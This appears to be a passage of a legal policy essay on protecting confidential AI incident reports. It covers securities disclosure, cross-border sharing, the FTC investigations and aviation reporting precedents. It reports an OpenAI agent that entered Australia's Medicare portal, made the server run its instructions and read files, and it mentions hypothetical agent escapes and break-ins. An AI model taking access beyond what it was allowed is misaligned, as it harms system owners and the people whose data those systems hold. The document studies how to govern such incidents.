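A statute protecting confidential incident reports could leave securities law unchanged. Banks are in a similar position. They generally can't publish their examiners' findings, but they must still disclose the material problems behind them. Exempting reported incidents from securities disclosure would be hard to defend, because investors would buy shares without knowing what officials knew, and a company with bad news could file an incident report to gain the right to stay silent.

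The strongest objection is that a quick announcement can help attackers. In May 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, partly because public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the government. The rule was still in force in September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella described it.

Congress could instead align the deadlines by allowing a delay while A and the government fix a dangerous flaw. The SEC allows telephone companies a similar delay of up to seven business days after they notify federal investigators of certain breaches of customer data. For AI incidents, the agency that receives the report could ask the Attorney General for a delay, so that A wouldn't have to ask separately. But A's staff, the officials and perhaps Company B would hold inside information in the meantime. Congress should therefore keep any delay short, end it once the flaw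 is fixed, and bar A and its executives from trading in A's shares while it lasts.

A third possibility is a rule that filing an incident report isn't evidence that the incident was material. A reporting law covers events that were dangerous or nearly so, while the SEC's test is whether investors would care. If each report counted as an admission, a company's lawyers would advise it either not to volunteer near misses or to announce all of them to investors. The rule would fit *Matrixx*, since a court would still look at what the report described. It should also prevent a company from defending its silence toward investors by pointing out that no reporting law had applied.

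The statute should probably include this rule, grant no exemption from securities law, and allow delayed disclosure only for flaws that others could exploit. The rule on materiality should be narrow enough that a shareholder can still prove that A knew about the escape on March 1, because a company shouldn't be able to hide that it told the government one thing and investors another.

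## The Australian Medicare breach: sharing reports between governments

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and the Australian government didn't find out until September. A developer in that position might report confidentially to its own government about harm in another country, but the American bills have no terms for sharing the report with that country's government.

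### From June 19 to September 15

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

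OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of old test runs that followed the Hugging Face breach. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most, but not all, of the delay.

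Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on September 23. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* calls it the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and offered to help create ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he also supported mandatory reporting.

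### Australia's proposals

On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it didn't publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three that matter here:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules.
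- Recommendation 8 is to consider new criminal laws, including an offense for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

The recommendations are not yet binding. They create no reporting duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose significant penalties.

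The limited-use rules in Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 let a company affected by a cyber incident voluntarily tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator about it. The government generally can't use what the company says to enforce civil laws against it, and courts generally can't admit the information as evidence against the company. Investigators can still use the information to look into a crime. Because Parliament wrote these rules for companies that suffer incidents, they probably wouldn't cover Developer A, whose own agent did the hacking.

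Recommendations 4 and 8 also conflict. The regulator would want A to explain what precautions it took and why they failed, but that explanation would help a prosecutor prove that A hadn't taken reasonable steps. If Parliament extended the limited-use rules to developers unchanged, the police could use A's report to find other evidence but couldn't put the report itself before a jury.

### If only Washington had known

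Suppose OpenAI had filed a confidential report with an American agency on August 12 and told nobody else. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Moran's bill, had it been in force, would have required the agency to warn the Australian government. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials might have read the rule limiting access to staff with "a specific need to know" as a reason not to warn Australia. The flaw in the portal could then have stayed open longer than it did.

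The criminal penalties in the Trade Secrets Act would make officials more cautious. The agency could probably have sent a warning, because a description of a flaw in Australia's own portal is unlikely to be OpenAI's trade secret. But an official holding A's whole report would want clearer legal permission before sending that warning.

Services Australia first needed to know which system the agent had entered, when, how, and what it had read or changed. OpenAI's email covered much of this in a few sentences. The engineer's analysis of why the agent misbehaved would not have helped the agency fix the flaw. A statute could therefore require the receiving agency to send the affected country a short warning immediately, and set separate terms for sharing the full report. The warning would rarely need to contain anything A has good reason to keep secret.

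### One report in three places

The Australian regulator might still want the full report to judge whether the same thing could happen again. Suppose Moran's bill has become law and Developer A reports a similar break-in to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department sends the report to the EU's AI Office, which later forwards it to Australia's new regulator.

| Who holds the report | What keeps it confidential | Which American protections still apply | Who could seek it there |
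|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Moran's bill and the Trade Secrets Act | All of them | Anyone, under FOIA, though the exemption should defeat the request |
| EU AI Office | Article 78 of the AI Act and the EU's rules on access to documents | None automatically; the AI Office might accept conditions set by Commerce | EU citizens and residents; national authorities |
| Australian regulator | Australia's Freedom of Information Act and any secrecy clause in the 2027 law | None automatically; the regulator might accept conditions set by the sender | Anyone, by request; litigants, by subpoena; the Senate |

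A's report would stay fairly secret in Brussels. Article 78 would cover it even though it came from Commerce. The EU's access rules also require the Commission to refuse a request if disclosure would harm international relations, even if the public has a strong interest in the document. But Moran's bar on enforcement doesn't bind the Commission, which could use the report to support a fine.

Section 33 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that a foreign government communicated in confidence. The Australian government doesn't have to show that releasing the information would cause harm, and no public-interest test can override the exemption. So a journalist might find it harder to obtain A's report if Commerce or the AI Office had passed it to the Australian government than if A had sent it directly.

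That exemption applies only to requests under the Act. In a lawsuit, an Australian judge weighs the public interest in secrecy, including any damage to international relations, against the need for the evidence. The judge could order both the regulator and A to produce their copies. Moran's bar on discovery would not apply in Australia.

The Senate can also demand documents from ministers, and it doesn't consider itself bound by the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers sometimes refuse, but in the Medicare case a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled it on November 23. Information Age reports that ABC News had also obtained OpenAI's email. A company that writes to a foreign agency in confidence could see its message published within months.

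If the Senate published A's report, Company B could read it online in California and use it as a guide to A's records, just as it could if a committee chair in Congress had read it aloud.

### When the EU may send the report on

Paragraph 5 of the AI Act's *Article 78* governs the second transfer. The Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU, but only where necessary and in accordance with international and trade agreements. They must already have a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement with those authorities that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

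Paragraph 5 permits sharing without requiring it, so Australia couldn't insist on receiving A's report. It also gives no test for whether another country's protection is adequate. The Commission might reasonably ask whether an Australian court or the Senate could release the report, and the answer would be yes. If "guaranteeing" meant that no court could order disclosure, hardly any democracy would qualify, so the word probably means enforceable duties with ordinary legal exceptions.

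The recipient must also be a regulatory authority. Australia's new AI regulator should qualify once Parliament creates it. Services Australia, which runs the portal, probably wouldn't qualify. Australia's AI Safety Institute might not either, because it has no power to regulate companies.

No arrangement under paragraph 5 for AI incident reports appears to be public. The Commission's AI Office signed an AI safety agreement with Singapore in 2024 that includes information exchange and joint testing, but such cooperation doesn't by itself supply the guarantee. Until an arrangement exists, the AI Office could warn Australia in general terms, because Article 78 preserves warnings across borders, but it would struggle to justify sending the full report.

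A could make sharing easier by consenting to it. Companies planning a merger often sign waivers that let American and European competition authorities discuss their confidential documents. A could sign a similar waiver for one report and one foreign regulator, perhaps leaving out the lawyer's memo. But A would be least willing to sign when the report is most damaging, so a government can't rely on consent alone.

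### What an American statute would have to add

Reports will also go to the United States, where FOIA has no general exemption for information from foreign governments. If Australia sent Commerce a confidential account of how an agent got into a government system, Commerce could classify the account and withhold it under Exemption 1, since Executive Order 13526 presumes that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information damages national security. But Commerce then couldn't show the account to most of the engineers who could use it. Exemption 4 might protect a company's business secrets in the account, but it would be a poor fit for a description of a government server.

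Congress solved this problem for the SEC in 1990 by letting it withhold records it obtained from a foreign securities regulator. The regulator must say in good faith that publishing the records would violate the regulator's own law, and the SEC must have obtained them under an agreement or an approved procedure. Congress expressly made the provision a FOIA Exemption 3 statute, but the SEC can't use it to withhold the records from Congress.

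A 2012 law on drug safety offers a model for sharing reports with other countries. The Food and Drug Administration can give certain trade secrets to a foreign government, but only after certifying that the government has the authority and a demonstrated ability to protect them. The recipient must agree in writing not to disclose the information unless the company consents or American officials declare a public health emergency. An AI statute could use the same test of demonstrated ability, with an exception for urgent warnings, since officials can't spend months assessing a country when an AI agent has already entered its servers.

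### The securities regulators' agreement

More than 120 securities regulators, including those of the United States and Australia, have signed a 2002 memorandum drawn up by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). They use it thousands of times a year, for example to obtain bank and trading records from another country. To join, a regulator must show that its domestic law lets it meet the memorandum's terms.

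Four of those terms would matter for AI incident reports:

- **Permitted use.** A regulator may use what it receives for the purpose stated in its request and for closely related purposes, including civil enforcement and criminal prosecution. Any other use needs the sender's consent.
- **Onward transfer.** The recipient must keep the material confidential, except for those permitted uses. Before passing it to a self-regulatory body such as a stock exchange, it must ensure that the body can keep it confidential too.
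- **Legal demands.** If someone serves the recipient with a legally enforceable demand for the material, it must notify the sender before complying and assert any exemptions or privileges available.
- **Refusal.** A regulator can decline a request that would require it to break its own law or that would harm the public interest.

The memorandum helps regulators catch people who break securities law, so its terms on use would expose Developer A rather than protect it. An AI arrangement would need nearly the opposite rule, under which the recipient could use A's report to find and fix dangers but not as evidence for a penalty. International aviation rules come closer. They bar the country investigating an accident from releasing cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm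 to future investigations. Countries can formally depart from these rules, and some have.

Australia would have reason to object to such a rule because its own health system was the target. It might accept the rule if the restriction covered only the copy of the report sent from Washington and left Australia's regulator free to demand logs, dates and testimony directly from A. Under the planned Australian law, A would probably have to notify Australia anyway, and that notice would have only the protection Australian law gave it. What Parliament does with Recommendation 4 may therefore matter more to A than any promise Australia makes to the United States.

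### Terms for AI, and their limits

An AI arrangement could copy IOSCO's notice of legal demands almost word for word, but it should also have the sender tell A about the demand, so that A can ask the foreign court to limit who sees the report. IOSCO's terms don't provide for this because a regulator often doesn't want the firm it is investigating to know about the request.

The rule on onward transfer should be stricter than IOSCO's. Otherwise, the AI Office might send the report to 27 national governments, each with its own records law, and Commerce would have no list of who held a copy. Requiring the sender's consent and a log for each transfer would help, with an exception for urgent warnings that leave out the analysis. Congress could also provide that sending a privileged memo abroad with the report does not waive the privilege, as the bank-examination statute does when a bank shows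 documents to a foreign banking authority, though only American courts would have to follow that rule.

Each government should also name an office that answers at any hour. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the United States and Australia have joined, requires its members to keep such a contact for criminal investigations. A similar contact for AI incidents would have spared Services Australia the 36-hour delay while OpenAI's email sat unread, though not the month that passed before OpenAI sent it.

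The arrangement couldn't guarantee that the report would stay secret. IOSCO's memorandum creates no binding legal obligations and doesn't override domestic law, so a regulator that received a valid court order would have to notify the sender, raise its objections and comply if it lost. A treaty could protect the report better if each country changed its law to match, but few legislatures would agree to keep evidence from their own courts at the request of a foreign company's government. A's lawyers would have to assume that a full report would get only as much protection as the least protective country likely to receive it provides. Commerce could reduce that risk by sending only the facts unless the other government explains why it needs the engineer's analysis.

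## The OpenAI and Anthropic investigations: protecting reporters without protecting misconduct

American enforcers are already demanding evidence from AI developers, while Australia is still deciding how far to protect developers that report incidents. On October 14, 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and eight states sued OpenAI. Some of the documents the FTC wants concern the kind of incident that a confidential reporting law would cover.

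### What the investigators want

The FTC's demands run to more than 50 pages each. They cover records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

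*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could be expensive and force changes to its models.

The states' suits are mostly about ChatGPT's conversations. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The states rely on consumer protection laws, which had already helped states win $942 million from Meta. Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was "lying to Iowans" about safety. OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants policies that apply to every AI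 company.

The table shows what the FTC would have lost if Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act had been in force and both companies had reported their agents' break-ins to the Secretary of Commerce.

| Document | Effect of Moran's bill | Should the FTC be able to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing claims and privacy policies | None | Yes. They are what the company told consumers |
| Warnings and test results from before the incident | Little, though the company might argue that facts repeated in its report are off limits | Yes. They show whether the claims were true |
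| Computer logs | The same | Yes |
| Engineer's analysis written afterward | Usually none | The facts, yes; her judgments are harder to decide |
| The incident report and its drafts | The FTC could read them but not bring a case based on them, unless the safety exception applied | Not as evidence, if it can get the facts elsewhere |

The FTC could manage without the last row. To prove deception, it has to show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers about something important to them, not that the company meant to mislead anyone. It can compare an advertisement with test results from the same month. A prosecutor who has to prove what executives knew would need the report more.

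The bill would affect the states' suits even less, because it would not require developers to report events like a harmful conversation with a teenager. This depends on how the bill defines an incident. If a law protected anything that a company chose to report as a safety incident, OpenAI could report a user's suicide and then argue that no state could use its account of what went wrong.

The timing of the subpoenas could discourage voluntary reports. They went out five days after the White House told developers to disclose every incident, and the FTC's chairman helps lead the group that gave the order. The order didn't prompt the investigation, which had begun in the summer, but a developer's lawyer would still notice that one part of the government was collecting evidence while another was asking for candor.

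### Excusing the conduct

Moran's bill restricts how a document can be used but leaves the company liable for what it did, while the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would remove some of that liability. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers conditional protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in June 2025, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no further action as of April 2026.

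The shield would apply when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use an AI product in their work. According to the summary in LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The shield would not cover reckless or willful conduct.

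Suppose a doctor uses Developer A's model to read a scan, and the model misses a tumor. Under the RISE Act, the patient couldn't sue A for carelessness, however good her evidence. If a law only restricted the use of A's incident report, she could still sue A and prove her case from the scan, the model's output and A's test results.

Lummis denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and points to the disclosures it requires (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025)). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants Congress to reject the bill. Its *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* argues that such bills work like a moratorium because they block states from passing and enforcing their own AI laws.

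The RISE Act's exchange of immunity for disclosure has some merit, because a doctor who reads about a model's weaknesses can avoid relying on it in the wrong cases. The same exchange would work poorly for incident reports, because they arrive after the harm and immunity would most benefit the developer that behaved worst. Company B would in effect lose its claim so that the government could get information.

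### Did protection raise reporting in Denmark?

Supporters of legal protection often cite Denmark, where a law that took effect in 2001 protected pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics who reported safety problems. Reports from controllers are said to have risen from about 15 to about 980 in a year.

The figures come from Naviair, the Danish air traffic control service, via GAIN Working Group E, part of an international aviation safety network. The larger figure is plausible, because the Danish government's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) lists 3,617 aviation reports in 2002, and about 24% of them, roughly 870, concerned air traffic.

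But the comparison is misleading because the two figures appear to count different things. The 15 earlier reports appear to have been losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together. The 980 include many other kinds of event, some of them small deviations or technical faults. Reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, about threefold. Pilots, who had already been filing reports, filed over 75% more.

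Even the threefold increase may not be due to protection alone, because the same law made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report. Naviair also briefed its controllers, set up a new investigation department and began telling reporters what it had learned from them. Comparing counts from before and after can't separate these causes or show whether reports became franker or flying became safer. For example, reports of private aircraft wrongly entering runways rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Officials saw the fall as an improvement after a safety campaign, but the count alone can't rule out that pilots had stopped reporting.

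An earlier Danish case is better evidence about secrecy. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to release reports. The next year the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007) in *Learning from Incidents*. The duty to report came later, so it can't explain the drop. Reports from Dutch controllers also fell by half after a prosecution over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon.

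Dekker and Laursen go further and write that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in reports. One of their sources is the head of incident investigation at Naviair, so their claim partly repeats the Danish evidence.

Other evidence suggests that protection often isn't enough. When American railroads got a protected reporting program, very few companies joined. In one survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law protects reporters, 33% admitted to not reporting safety information or reporting too little. The figure for an earlier group of Australian pilots was 53%, though nobody knows whether the law explains the difference. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of harmful events in a sample of Medicare patients, partly because they hadn't recognized many of them as reportable. A clear definition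 of an incident might fix that problem, which legal protection can't.

The Danish law also differs from the American AI bills in two ways. First, it protects individuals, who risk their licenses and jobs, and an AI company facing a lawsuit may weigh the risks of reporting differently. Second, it excludes accidents, so its protection seldom deprives an injured person of evidence. Denmark's experience therefore supports protecting reports of near misses, but it is much less relevant to a break-in with a victim like Company B.

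### Where to draw the line on misconduct

Most protective schemes exclude some kinds of misconduct. GAIN Working Group E distinguishes four levels: human error, negligence (failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed), recklessness (consciously taking an obvious and unjustified risk) and intentional violation. Britain's aviation authority promised not to prosecute inadvertent violations it learned about only from reports, except in cases of gross negligence. Alaska Airlines generally accepted employees' reports of simple negligence, but not of willful disregard for safety.

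New Zealand shows why the wording of the statute matters. Its aviation authority decided to use mandatory reports in enforcement only where someone had been reckless. But aviation law still punished carelessness, and the authority believed this made many people hesitate to report.

The argument for excluding recklessness is that a company that knowingly ran a dangerous test shouldn't be able to shield its confession. But recklessness is easy to allege. The states' suits already accuse OpenAI of "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct", according to the headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). If an allegation were enough to remove a report's protection, every plaintiff would allege recklessness, and Developer A's engineer could not rely on that protection when she wrote her report.

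How wide the exception should be depends on what the law protects. Immunity for the conduct needs a wide exception, covering at least recklessness, because otherwise the victim of a reckless developer could recover nothing. The exception to a use restriction could be limited to intentional crimes and fraud in the report itself, because B can still prove recklessness from an independent source. However, a reckless near miss may leave no evidence outside the company, which is a good reason to require A to keep its logs.

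The crime-fraud exception to lawyer-client privilege covers communications that further a continuing or future crime, such as asking a lawyer how to hide evidence. An honest report about a past crime doesn't further that crime, so the exception wouldn't apply. Legislators who want to exclude such reports from protection would have to write that into the statute.

### Letting a judge read the report

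Private review by a judge can keep plaintiffs from gaining access to confidential reports merely by alleging misconduct. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), a tax investigation involving the Church of Scientology, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may examine material in private to decide whether the crime-fraud exception applies. The party requesting this review must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that it may reveal a crime or fraud. An AI statute could copy this test, so that someone seeking a report would need evidence, such as a log entry or a witness's account, before a judge would read it.

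The review takes time, and B has to argue about a document it hasn't seen. A judge may also be unable to tell whether an engineer's description of a safeguard shows recklessness or an ordinary mistake. The court could appoint a neutral expert and make A pay for the expert if the judge finds A had no reasonable basis for withholding the passage.

### Late and false reports

Many protective schemes set a deadline for reporting. Denmark allows 72 hours, Britain's aviation scheme allowed 96, and Alaska Airlines expected a report within 24. A deadline stops a company from gaining protection by filing a report only after a journalist calls.

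The Danish reporting period runs from the event, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). That suits a controller who sees two aircraft come too close. But an AI developer may find an incident in its logs months later, so the developer's deadline should run from discovery.

Even then, a strict deadline can discourage late reports. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach about a month after recording it. If a law had removed all protection after 72 hours, the company would have had one less reason to report the breach at all. It would be better to fine a late reporter for the delay but keep the report protected, unless the company filed only after learning that someone else had found the incident.

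A company that knowingly lies in a report should lose protection for the whole report, and prosecutors should be able to show it to a jury. The word "knowingly" matters because first reports are often wrong. If an honest mistake about the cause could remove the protection, A's lawyers would delete every guess, including the correct ones.

### What victims and the public should get

Lawmakers could also guarantee victims access to the facts, for example by having reports put facts and analysis in separate sections. In the states' cases, the most important evidence is the transcripts of what ChatGPT told its users. A family suing over a death should be able to get the relevant conversations whether or not OpenAI has attached them to an incident report. Logs may contain other people's conversations, so a judge should be able to protect those people's privacy by limiting which conversations the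 family sees.

A right to the facts does little for a victim who doesn't know about the incident. The statute could require A to tell Company B that the agent entered its servers, when it did so, and what it read or changed. A might resist because this would invite a lawsuit, but B also needs the information to secure its systems.

The public could get anonymized summaries, which would let outsiders check whether the government is acting on what it learns. Denmark's authority published annual reports that were mainly statistics until 2003, then added analysis and an account of what it had done in response.

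Anonymity is easier to preserve in aviation, though. Denmark had more than 6,000 license holders and about 1,700 registered aircraft. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers under California's definition, OpenAI and xAI. Even if the number has grown, a summary mentioning "an agent that entered a health insurance portal" would identify the company. The agency could combine incidents from several companies, or publish the cause without the date and target. If it removed much more, other developers would learn little.

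### Expiry dates

An expiry date could apply to the law or to each report. If the law lapsed after, say, five years, Congress would have to ask whether reporting had increased and whether victims had lost cases because of the shield. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took this approach to a different clause in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June 2026. That clause would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

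The protection could lapse because Congress is busy, as happened with the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats. Reports filed before a lapse should keep their protection. Otherwise, companies will hesitate to file as the expiration date approaches.

If each report's confidentiality expired after ten years, researchers and the public could then read it. By that time, most legal claims would be too old to bring and most technical details would be out of date. But the engineer's criticism of a colleague might still embarrass both of them, so the agency should remove individuals' names before it releases the report.

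### Protecting the engineer

The company can have strong protection while its engineer has very little. Denmark's law instead protects the person who reports and makes it an offense to break confidentiality. Naviair keeps reports in a locked compartment, and its investigators can give a reporter's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or a competence problem. Managers can order retraining, but not as a punishment.

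California's ban on retaliation protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. LawAI points out that, given SB 53's 50-person threshold, a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count as catastrophic. Other employees are protected only when they report violations of the law. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

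These limits could matter to Developer A's engineer. If she reported a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, A could argue that the break-in threatened no catastrophe and that SB 53 hadn't required a report. She might still qualify under California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believed that the break-in was illegal. Her choice of recipient would also matter, because the section on catastrophic risks, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lists the Attorney General and federal authorities but not Cal OES, the office that collects incident reports.

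The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would not deter a large developer. The engineer's lawsuit is a bigger threat, because she can seek damages and a court order, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to A. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to any employee who uses it. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company doesn't have to share her complaint with an executive she accuses.

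Safety advocates disagree about how far the law should go. One complained that legislators had "winnowed" the protection down to certain employees and threats, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other safety groups, some of them funded by AI companies, warned that too many transparency requirements could hold back leading developers.

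A broader proposal in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports of security flaws and of dangers to public safety, even if nobody had broken the law. Representative Obernolte helped introduce the House version.

Obernolte and Trahan then put a narrower protection in the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it covered employees and contractors who lawfully reported a violation of federal AI law. An employee who lost her job could get it back, with double back pay, damages and legal costs. But a near miss often violates no law, so an engineer who reported one might have been unprotected. A month later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER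 Act without any protection against retaliation.

Legal protection for the company can even hurt the engineer. Suppose she warns her manager about the test environment, the agent escapes, and A dismisses her. A's incident report records her warning. Under Moran's bill, she could not use that report in a lawsuit against A, because the bill bars its use in any civil case against the developer that filed it. She would have to prove she gave the warning using her own messages, which A may control. A might also claim that its confidentiality rules forbid her to discuss the incident with the FTC.

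Congress could prevent both problems by letting employees use the report in retaliation cases, under a judge's supervision, and by never letting the company's protection stop an employee from speaking to an authority. It could also extend the use restriction to the engineer, so that prosecutors couldn't use her candid analysis against her unless she had committed an intentional crime or lied. The judge could release only the passages about the employee and her warning, which could address a concern developers might raise, that disgruntled employees will use retaliation suits to expose their reports.
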